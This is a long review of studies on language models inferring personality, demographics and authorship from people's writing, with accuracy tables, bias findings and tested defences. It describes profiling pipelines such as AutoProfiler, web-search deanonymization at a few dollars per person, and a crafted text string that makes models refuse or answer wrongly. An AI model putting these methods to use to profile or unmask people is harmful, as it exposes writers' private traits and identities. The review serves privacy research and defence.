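One could argue in the models' defense that self-reports are too biased and noisy to judge them by. Matšenas and colleagues add that nobody can observe true personality directly, so checking one measure against another is always somewhat circular.

Random error in the questionnaires explains part of the low correlations. In the Italian study, the reliability for agreeableness was only .32, and correcting for it raises the correlation from .14 to about .25. This probably overcorrects, as with other two-question scales. Peters and Matz used a 100-item questionnaire, which has much less random error, but still got a correlation of only .29.

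Peters and Matz had friends' ratings for 68 users. GPT-4's scores correlated with these ratings at .28 on average, no better than with the users' self-reports, and the friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at .30. GPT-4 should have agreed better with the friends if the main problem were that people don't know themselves. With so few people, though, the correlations could easily be off by .2 in either direction. On conscientiousness, the models' scores agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the self-reports. The scores and ratings may both reflect something the users missed, or a shared stereotype of what a conscientious person posts.

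Comparing the models' scores with people's behaviour tests them without relying on anyone's opinion of a person's character. Wright and colleagues report that the scores predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, and the university's press release mentions stress, social behaviour and whether people had sought treatment. This shows that the scores contain useful information, but not necessarily about personality, because someone who mentions a bad week or a therapist in a diary has nearly stated the outcome.

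A model's measured accuracy can vary greatly with the criterion used to judge it. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments*, models trained to predict people's direct ratings of the texts reached an average correlation of .83 with those ratings. This figure measures agreement with readers, not with the writers' own answers, and a company advertising it as accuracy would need to make that clear.

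### Errors by gender and age

An average correlation can also hide larger errors for some groups. Peters and Matz found that both models made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, but that GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion.

The models exaggerated some gender differences and missed others. In the questionnaires, women scored about .15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness. In GPT-4's ratings, the gap was about .89. (Both figures are converted from the paper's test statistics.) Some widening is justified, because ratings based on weak evidence should vary less than people do, so a gap of the same raw size is larger in standard deviations. But even perfectly calibrated ratings with GPT-4's accuracy would show a gap of only about .47. On neuroticism, women rated themselves about .43 standard deviations higher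 than men, but neither model's ratings differed significantly by gender.

However, the models' estimates correlated with self-reports about as strongly among men as among women, so the models ranked people within each gender about equally well. The errors matter when comparing a man with a woman, because the man will tend to look less agreeable than his own answers suggest.

GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users than for younger ones on openness and conscientiousness but smaller errors on agreeableness, while GPT-4 showed no significant differences. "Older" means above the median age of a group whose average age was 24, so the study can't show how well models judge people in their sixties. In the chatbot experiment, Peters and colleagues found few differences by age, gender, race, education or income, but they describe this as preliminary because the groups were small.

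### What a correlation of .3 allows

Scores this weak can still be useful to someone who targets large numbers of people and loses little by being wrong about some of them, such as an advertiser. If the advertiser selects the tenth of users with the highest inferred extraversion, and the scores correlate at .3 with the trait, about 71% of those selected will be above average in extraversion, compared with 50% of a random selection.

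Researchers can also compare groups, because random errors average out. Suppose people in one region are .2 standard deviations more agreeable than people in another. The inferred scores would show a gap of only about .06, but with 5,000 people from each region, that is three times the standard error. A larger sample does not reduce systematic errors, however. If one sample had ten percentage points more women, GPT-4's exaggerated gender gap could by itself produce a difference of about .09, larger than the .06 that comes from the real difference between regions.

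Employers already use group exercises to judge individual applicants, and *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) tested whether language models could infer the personalities of 363 people from simulated discussions of this kind. Suppose a model's scores correlate at .3 with conscientiousness, and it rates an applicant higher than 90% of people. The best estimate is that the applicant is more conscientious than about 65% of people, with a one-in-three chance of being below average. The 95% range for the applicant's conscientiousness runs from the 7th percentile to the 99th, compared with roughly the 3rd to the 97th without the score.

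The model's score is even less useful to the employer, who presumably cares about conscientiousness because it predicts good work. Conscientiousness has a correlation of about .25 with job performance, and the score has a correlation of .3 with conscientiousness. If the score is related to performance only through conscientiousness, its correlation with performance is .3 × .25, or about .08. An employer who used the score to pick out better-than-average workers would be right about 52% of the time.

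## Language models inferring demographics from Reddit posts

Language models estimate personality only weakly from ordinary posts, but they are much better at inferring a writer's location, age or marital status. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user. GPT-4's first guesses matched 85.5% of the researchers' recorded answers. Many later studies reuse their method or data.

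The users had written 5,814 comments between 2012 and early 2016, or about 11 each. The researchers gave each model no worked examples and told it to reason through a user's comments, then give its three best guesses for every attribute. A guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the recorded age. A guess of "Ohio" did not count as correct for someone from Cleveland, Ohio.

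| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct | Users with a recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 279 |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 41 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 165 |
| Location | 86.2% | 232 |
| Age | 78.3% | 120 |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 74 |
| Education | 67.8% | 115 |
| Income | 62.5% | 40 |

GPT-4's three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. Larger models did better, with accuracy rising from 51% for the smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family to 66% for the largest. To check whether models had memorised the comments, the researchers gave several of them the beginnings of 720 longer comments to continue. The models reproduced little except well-known jokes, quotations and web addresses.

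GPT-4 processed all 520 users' profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Two people spent 112 hours on the same profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour.

### Clues that depend on knowing the world

In one example, a commenter complained about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection on their commute, waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, a city particularly associated with hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane.

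This inference relies on a fact about Melbourne rather than on the writer's style. A word-counting program could make it only if enough of the Melbourne writers in its training data had mentioned hook turns, whereas GPT-4 had already learned what they were. Such a clue can also be far stronger evidence than a punctuation habit. If 1% of a forum's members live in Melbourne, and they are 200 times as likely as other members to mention a hook turn, a single mention raises the probability that the writer lives there from 1% to about 67%.

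World knowledge can also reveal a writer's gender. In another example, a Swiss student mentions doing "obligatory RS" before university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men.

GPT-4 can also use correlations between attributes. Staab and colleagues tested this separately on US census records, having it predict people's income, sex and place of birth from facts such as their occupation and district. It did almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. A model that has inferred someone's job and city can therefore make a reasonable guess at their income, even if they never mention money.

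The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 5 by how hard it was for a person to infer. For example, if someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, inferring their age is level 2. If they say instead that they were in first grade, it is level 3, because the reader has to know how old first-graders are. At levels 4 and 5, the labellers could search the web. About 74% of the answers were level 1 or 2.

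The researchers next tried to remove the evidence from the posts by using a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service to replace names, places, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks. They then asked GPT-4 again about location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The table shows the results for all five attributes together.

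| Difficulty for a person | Answers | Original comments | After anonymisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool worked best when the writer had nearly stated the answer. After anonymisation, GPT-4 was less accurate on the easiest answers than on those at level 3, because the tool could delete a city's name but left in indirect clues such as "hook turn". Level 4 does not fit this pattern, probably because many of its answers depended on something a person would look up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool removes such names. The drop at level 5 is only one answer out of 13, so it shows very little.

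### What the 85.5% measures

The researchers inferred the recorded answers by reading the same profiles as the models, rather than getting them from the Reddit users. They could also see which forum each comment came from, information the models did not have. The score therefore measures agreement with the researchers' inferences.

A second person labelled about a quarter of the dataset. Where both people were at least "quite certain", they agreed on 222 of 246 answers, or 90%, so GPT-4 agreed with the labels nearly as often as another careful person did. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the 222 answers on which both people agreed, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been questionable labels. It may also have been marked correct for some mistakes that it shared with the labellers.

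The choice of profiles matters more. The researchers took comments only from 381 forums that they expected to reveal personal attributes, including many devoted to a particular city or state. They also dropped 118 of their 1,184 answers as too uncertain.

The remaining 1,066 answers cover about 26% of the 4,160 possible ones (eight attributes for each of 520 users). For income, the researchers had a usable answer for only 40 users, and GPT-4 was right about 25 of them. This result doesn't measure how well it could guess the income of the other 480.

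GPT-4 correctly inferred the sex of 273 of the 279 users who had a label for it, or 97.8%. If it had guessed at random for the other 241, its accuracy across all 520 users would have been about 76%. Its true accuracy across all 520 is probably higher than that, since a model can use evidence too weak for a careful person to base a label on.

The overall average also depends on how many labels each attribute has. Sex and relationship status, which have only a few possible answers, made up 42% of the labels. If all eight attributes counted equally, GPT-4 would have scored 81%.

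The experiment shows that when a patient human investigator can work out a fact about someone from their comments, GPT-4 usually can too, for about 1% of the cost. This matters for privacy because cost used to limit how many people anyone could profile. The 85.5% figure covers only facts that a human investigator could work out, so it is not the chance that a randomly chosen Reddit user's income or age would be exposed.

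### Comparing guesses with what writers report

Users of the dating site OkCupid stated their own details in their profiles, so these labels don't depend on another reader's judgment. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 read an average of 300 words by each of about 300 people who had used the site in 2012. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for everyone.

| Trait | Commonest answer | GPT-3.5 |
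|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 was useful for the first three traits, but on sexuality it would have done far better by answering "straight" every time, because it was much too ready to conclude that someone belonged to a minority. It did seem to pick up some relevant evidence, since its probabilities for sexuality became more accurate than using each group's share of the population once the experimenters adjusted its stated probabilities to match how often it was right.

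The model's accuracy on gender depended little on words that explicitly revealed the writer's gender. In an earlier run, removing profiles that contained such words lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. On student essays about set topics, the model was 80% accurate.

Results are weaker when the model is given only one post. Yu, Símon and Wilson, in *The Neighborhood* (2026), gave GPT-4o 100 single Reddit posts from an existing labelled dataset. It identified gender correctly 76% of the time and the right age band, out of five, 41% of the time. A small model they trained on other posts from the dataset scored 72% on gender and 66% on age. With only 100 posts, the difference on gender could easily be chance, but the difference on age is too large for that.

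Yu and colleagues then recruited 262 people, telling them they would be trying out a new social media platform. All the other users were bots, with posts written by a language model. After at least five minutes of posting, liking and commenting, participants learned the real purpose of the study and could ask for a report of what GPT-4o had inferred about them. About one in six declined. For the rest, GPT-4o inferred gender correctly 78% of the time and age 43% of the time, judged against details they had given the recruitment company.

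The researchers conclude that likes and follows made GPT-4o more accurate than single posts did, but the rise was only two percentage points, which is well within sampling error. GPT-4o could also see each person's display name, biography and stated location, and a first name is often enough to reveal gender. The score for age is unimpressive, because if the researchers used the same five bands as before, answering "27 to 45" for everyone would have been right about half the time.

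The participants were more impressed, describing themselves as surprised, intrigued or "freaked out" when the report was right. Some were glad that it had described them so well. Some who received a wrong answer had expected it because they had put false details in their profiles, and several were pleased that GPT-4o had underestimated their age. Most had called themselves "very protective" of their personal information before seeing the report. Afterwards, 56.7% said they expected to think more carefully about what they revealed online, but the study did not check whether they did.

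Errors can also fall mainly on particular groups. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people directly stated such things as their age, gender or religion, then had an open model, Llama 3.3, infer the rest. Its F1 scores, averaged across groups in proportion to their size, were .86 for country, .76 for gender and .51 for age. (The filter may have left in the names of local places, which would make the country easier to guess.)

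But the model misidentified half of the women as men, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It also placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: technical topics suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and contemporary interests suggest someone young. The last assumption would lead the model to underestimate older people's ages, as the human crowds did with older Twitter users.

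Better evidence for the original claim comes from people who have written a lot. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex in a tag beside their username. They removed comments that directly stated the user's age or sex, leaving an average of 450 comments per person. GPT-4o used a structured index of each person's comments and was right about age 80.8% of the time and about sex 88.5%.

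Giving GPT-4o the whole history at once, as Staab and colleagues had done with their shorter profiles, worked even better. It was right 94.8% of the time across the two attributes for the 143 users whom every method could handle. The figure could be lower for other users, because those who display their age and sex may also be less guarded in their comments.

| What the model read | Source of the right answer | Gender or sex | Age |
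|---|---|---|---|
| One Reddit post | Existing dataset | 76% | 41% (five bands) |
| About 300 words of a dating profile | The writer | 86% | 66% (two bands) |
| About 11 Reddit comments | The researchers | 97.8% | 78.3% (within five years) |
| About 450 Reddit comments | The writer's tag | 88.5% | 80.8% (close guess, or a range containing the age) |

The models and scoring rules differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Accuracy rises with the amount of text across all rows except the one with the researchers' own labels. This makes sense for clues like the hook turn, since someone who writes 450 comments has many more chances to mention one.

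None of these tests can fully separate age from the way people of that age usually write. As Lee points out, formal writing and older authors often go together in ordinary data, so a model can score well by treating formal writing as a sign of an older author, and then fail on a teenager who writes formally.

### Newer models

Moving to a newer model has improved accuracy only slightly on SynthPAI, the standard benchmark. Language models wrote its comments while playing invented people, so researchers can share them without exposing anyone. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 each profiled 300 of these characters, either in response to a single request or as part of a system called AutoProfiler. In AutoProfiler, one copy of the model plans, another collects comments, a third extracts facts and a fourth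 resolves contradictions.

| Attribute | GPT-4, single request | GPT-5, single request | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Education | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
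| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

On average, GPT-5 scored about two points higher than GPT-4, and AutoProfiler added about nine more. But when Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o on a filtered version of the benchmark, a single request scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler scored 88.3%. On the real Reddit histories, AutoProfiler failed to finish for 64 of the 208 users. So it isn't clear that dividing the work among agents helps much.

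Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, found no clear progress on a smaller set of 525 synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues had released. GPT-4o scored 71.2% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4%. GPT-4 had scored 73.7% in the original paper, but there it could also see the question each comment was answering. Short synthetic comments may contain too little evidence for a better model to score higher. The much stronger models of late 2026 are more likely to show an advantage on long comment histories, where the evidence is scattered.

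Du and colleagues also tested AutoProfiler on real people's tweets. They masked the names, places and numbers in tweets by academics and PhD students, then checked the inferred facts against the writers' public web pages. With GPT-5, AutoProfiler got 90% of the facts right for academics and 91% for PhD students. These figures cover only the facts that the system output. People with public professional pages may also tweet more openly about their work than others. Profiling one person with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59.

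### Defences and what they cost

People are not good at protecting themselves from these inferences. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 Americans read short SynthPAI comments and judged which attributes a language model could infer from them. They did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Their rewrites hid it 28% of the time, which was better than Rescriber, a specialised privacy tool, but worse than ChatGPT. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, because it changes the wording but leaves the clue in place. Making the comment more general or more ambiguous worked better.

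The strongest defences automate that kind of rewriting. One model, the attacker, infers what it can from the text, another rewrites the text to remove the clues, and the two repeat the process until little can be inferred. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compared several such systems on 723 SynthPAI comments, using the language model GLM-5 both as the attacker and to judge how much of the original meaning survived.

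| Defence | Attributes still inferred | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 100% |
| Azure redaction | 61.0% | 93.6% |
| Rewriting by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 75.0% |
| Rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 75.5% |
| GRASP, balanced setting | 26.0% | 60.9% |
| GRASP, most private setting | 19.5% | 42.1% |

Redaction barely lowered accuracy here, though it had lowered GPT-4's accuracy considerably on the real Reddit comments. The earlier test covered only attributes that the tool was designed to hide, and many of the real comments stated those attributes outright.

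GRASP is a small model that runs on the user's own computer, so the private text never goes to another company. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained it by rewarding rewrites that kept the original meaning and left a simulated attacker unable to guess confidently. They penalised every confident guess, including wrong ones. When they penalised only correct guesses, GRASP disguised clues just well enough to mislead the simulated attacker, and GLM-5, a stronger model, could still recover many of them.

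It costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, each round of checking and rewriting takes about 14 seconds, so a comment that goes through the maximum of five rounds takes over a minute. A bigger drawback is that the most private setting loses more than half of the meaning, by GLM-5's estimate.

Protection also varies by attribute. In the balanced setting, GRASP reduced the share of correct guesses about location from 47% to 5%, but the share for income rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. For gender, it fell from 88% to 42%, but the protection is weaker than that drop suggests, because an attacker guessing at random would be right about half the time.

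Yan and colleagues tried to make the rewriting more precise by identifying the words a model relies on most to make an inference. Their method reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on the synthetic examples from 71% to 27% or 28%, depending on which model did the rewriting. They also found a way to add a short string of text that makes a model refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. By itself, the refusal version reduced accuracy to below 7% on several open models and left the writer's own words almost unchanged. But creating the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and an attacker who noticed the string could delete it.

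Most of these results come from single comments, but an attacker can read everything a person has posted. If 5% of rewritten comments still revealed the writer's city, someone with 50 comments about local life would have two or three that revealed it.

Deleting the most revealing posts also gives only limited protection. Khan and colleagues had their system cite the posts behind each inference, typically about 3% of a user's history. They then took 30 Reddit users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran the system again. It still got 73% of the attributes right, compared with 88% after deleting the same number of posts at random.

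## Language models naming the author of an anonymous text

The newest language models can often name the author of an anonymous text from that text alone, without searching the web. They succeed mainly with people whose earlier writing seems to have been in the models' training data, so someone who has published a lot is much more likely to be identified than someone who hasn't.

Long before this, programs could pick one author out of a very large group if they had other writing by that author to compare. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) gave a program three posts from a blog and had it look for the rest of that blog among 100,000 others by comparing habits of style. For example, people differ in how often they use "since" rather than "because", as Narayanan's post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material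 Posted Online?* (2012) explains. The program's first guess was right about 20% of the time. When it answered only if it was confident, it was right 80% of the time and identified about 10% of all the authors, according to a passage by the researchers quoted in Slashdot's *Anonymous Cowards, Deanonymized* (2012).

In April 2026, well-known writers began to report that a chatbot could recognise their writing without other samples to compare it with. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words of an unpublished draft to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different blogger. A friend got the same result from Claude on his own computer, so it wasn't just taking her name from her account. *Will AI end anonymity?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes a column in which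 Megan McArdle tested Claude on the opening chapters of two novels she had abandoned. Claude needed 1,441 words of one and 1,132 of the other to identify her. Such stories can't show how often the models fail, because people have less reason to write about a chatbot that didn't recognise them.

### One text and no list of suspects

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) systematically tested whether language models can name the author of an anonymous text. They gave five models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked who wrote each one. The models had no web access, no samples of anyone's writing and no list of possible authors. They had to give a name (or a username, for Reddit comments), their evidence and a confidence level.

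Most of the texts were peer reviews, in which researchers assess each other's papers, often anonymously. The largest set contained 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the correct author.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
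|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| New papers on language processing | 90 | 57.3 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 10.1 |
| Published journal reviews | 789 | 39.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 24.1 | 9.9 |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

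(For the papers and the journal reviews, the table leaves out texts that an AI detector classed as AI-written. Naming any one of a paper's authors counted as correct.)

Random guessing would score almost zero on every row. For example, picking names at random from ICML's public list of 3,672 reviewers would be right less than once in 3,000 tries. The 55.5% figure allows for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Exact matching lowers it to 50.2%, but the researchers checked the looser matching and found few false matches.

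When the researchers gave Fable the list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list. Fable therefore named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews by people on the list.

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable named the author for 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words, which is long for Reddit, so the 31% probably overstates how often Fable could name the writer of a typical comment.

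### Ruling out memorised answers

Desai and colleagues used texts that the models could not have seen with the writer's name attached, since a model that had could name the writer from memory without recognising the style. ICML never made public who wrote which review, and among the researchers, only Hal Daumé, who had co-chaired the conference's program, had access to those reviews. Four of the researchers and two doctoral students supplied the 398 private reviews from their own files.

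Everything else appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have trained on any of it. It still named the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments and an author of 43% of the papers. The test is slightly less conclusive for Fable, which came out in November. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but a cutoff generally covers only the main phase of training, so later training could have included some of these texts.

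Information about the user could also reveal the author. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model quoted the account holder's e-mail address when attributing a text the account holder had written. The researchers ran nearly all the reported tests through a channel that carries no such details.

### Recognising familiar writers

The best explanation for the results is that the models have learned from particular people's earlier work how they write and what they write about. On Reddit, accuracy rose steeply with how much the account had posted in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026, just before Fable's knowledge cutoff.

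| Posts and comments in that year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The pattern was the same for fiction. Fable recognised 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads and all 34 stories by the 24 authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

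The researchers also asked the models to rate how familiar they were with each name, from 0 to 3, without showing them any text. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 1.3% of the texts by people it rated 0, and Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed 4.2%. Both correctly attributed about 60% of the texts by people they rated 3. On the ICML reviews, Fable's accuracy was 0% for reviewers it rated 0 and 76% for those it rated 3.

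Part of this is unavoidable, since a model is unlikely to produce a username that never appeared in its training data. But the ratings also predicted success among Reddit accounts that had posted about equally often. Opus named between 17% and 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

The evidence that training exposure causes this is still indirect, because the companies don't disclose their training data. As a substitute, Desai and colleagues counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of text. This count had a correlation of only .31 with how often Fable recognised the reviewer, but that was higher than the correlation for the reviewer's number of papers (.13) or citations (.11).

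In another experiment, researchers gave Opus a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked it to name the author of each comment. Opus named the intended account from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither rated as familiar nor had identified. This difference is hard to explain unless Opus has learned something about how the people in the first group write, even if a human reader might not find the imitations convincing.

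*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that open-source models failed when they had only labels for the candidate authors, and improved when given samples of each author's writing. Even with the samples, they could not attribute texts reliably.

Recognition depends so much on the writer that averages such as 31% describe hardly anyone's risk. When Fable attributed each Reddit comment five times, it was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%. It was right all five times for 93% of comments by the users most familiar to it, compared with 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users.

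A model can be familiar with a writer who isn't famous. Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities to have written anything online, but Opus 4.7 named him from his blog posts. Accuracy also varies by forum. Fable named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums because it helps models write code.

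Models can identify an author even when the account has a low familiarity rating. Of the 126 Reddit comments that Argon attributed correctly, 70 came from accounts whose average rating was below 1.5. More reasoning can also help with less familiar accounts. On 19 accounts that Fable rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it was right about 90% of the time at every setting.

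### How far to trust a confident answer

Fable's confidence ratings would help someone trying to unmask a writer decide which of its guesses to believe. Across the stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments, Fable gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct, compared with about 7% of the rest. Overall it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%.

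Other models' confidence was less informative. When their confidence met the same threshold, Opus was right 76% of the time, and Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right a little over half the time. DeepSeek's confidence was at least 25% for 72% of its answers, but only 7% of those were correct.

In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable, the strongest model, confidently named the right author for 21.7% of the texts and the wrong one for 3.4%, so 87% of its confident answers were correct. They conclude that anyone can rely on the strongest model's confident answers and be right almost every time. That is true of their texts, but the 87% depends on how many of the writers the model can recognise. If another collection had only a tenth as many recognisable writers and the rate of confident mistakes stayed the same, Fable would confidently name the right author for about 2.2% of the texts, and only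 39% of its confident answers would be correct. Detecting rare traits has the same problem, but a false alarm here means accusing a named person of writing something they didn't write.

A stricter threshold reduces the danger. Only 0.3% of all Fable's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

### Style, content and paraphrasing

The models' explanations usually mention both style and content. For Joyce Carol Oates's story "Lost Child", Fable cited fragmentary sentences and menacing speech without quotation marks, and called the combination of syntax and subject matter characteristic of her. Tests that change the text are better evidence of how a model reached its answer, because its explanation doesn't prove this.

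The most obvious clue in a review is a citation of the reviewer's own work. Fable named 80% of the journal reviewers who included one and 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews had one, so these citations can't account for most of the correct answers.

Subject matter explains more of the results for papers than for reviews. Desai and colleagues gave Opus only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. At least one was an author for 53% of 34 papers, compared with 76% when Opus read the full text and named likely authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) likewise found that titles and abstracts help models narrow down which of five experts in the field is the author, a much easier task than naming someone without a list. For journal reviews, however, Opus named the right reviewer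 only 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review itself.

Paraphrasing helps separate style from content. The researchers had Argon rewrite each text twice to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus who had written the originals.

| Texts | Original | Paraphrased | Share of accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
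| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 81% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

(The journal reviews and papers here include some that the detector classed as AI-written.)

Wording seems to matter most in the private reviews, perhaps because reviewers in one field raise similar points about similar papers. A new research paper or a story has more content specific to its author. The last column is only a rough measure of how much content contributes, because a paraphrase can keep some habits of style and lose some of the meaning.

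Paraphrasing gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to recognise. Opus correctly identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still identified between 27 and 28 on average after the stories were paraphrased. The researchers didn't test paraphrasing against Fable, the strongest model.

Models rarely refused to answer. Fable and Opus refused fewer than 2% of the texts in the main tests. But when the researchers used Claude Code, Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, so stronger safeguards are possible. The most common reason it gave for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person.

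### Searching for writers the model doesn't know

A model can still identify someone it has never encountered if that person has left traces elsewhere. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave earlier models web access or a pool of candidates. One test used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of these people's posts, then had a model search the web for each person. It found the right person in 226 cases (67%) and named the wrong person in 25. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

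In a larger test by Lermen and colleagues, models had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When 99% of the proposed matches were correct (99% precision), the system found 45% of the accounts (45% recall). An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as cities and employers, found 0.1%.

The system relied on what people wrote about rather than their style, so it improved when there was more to compare. In a test that linked people's activity in a general film forum on Reddit to their activity in specialist ones, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

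Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may be too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. People who link to their own LinkedIn page are probably not very guarded, and two halves of one Reddit account are more alike than two accounts that someone keeps separate. Their most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. The model gave names for 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Nine of the names seemed right on a manual check, but nobody could confirm them.

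Precision also depends on whether the person is in the candidate pool at all. Let π be the share of people who are in the pool. Of those, the system matches a share T correctly and a share W to the wrong account. Of the people who are not in the pool, it matches a share F to somebody anyway. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a model matches a text to the right person 50% of the time and to the wrong person 2% of the time when the author is in the candidate pool. When the author is not in the pool, it still matches the text to someone 1% of the time. If every author is in the pool, 96% of the matches are correct. If only one author in a hundred is in the pool, 33% are correct.

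Lermen and colleagues report that a stricter threshold can overcome this, with recall of about 9% at 90% precision even when only one person in 10,000 has a match. But that precision would require a false-match rate of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 people without a match. Even with no false matches among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of the system's matches would be correct.

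### From a name to a trait

Naming a writer can reveal facts that the text doesn't contain. A reader who learns that Oates wrote "Lost Child" can find out that she was born in 1938, even if nothing in the story suggests its author's age. A name is less useful for inferring personality, since few people's scores on personality questionnaires are public.

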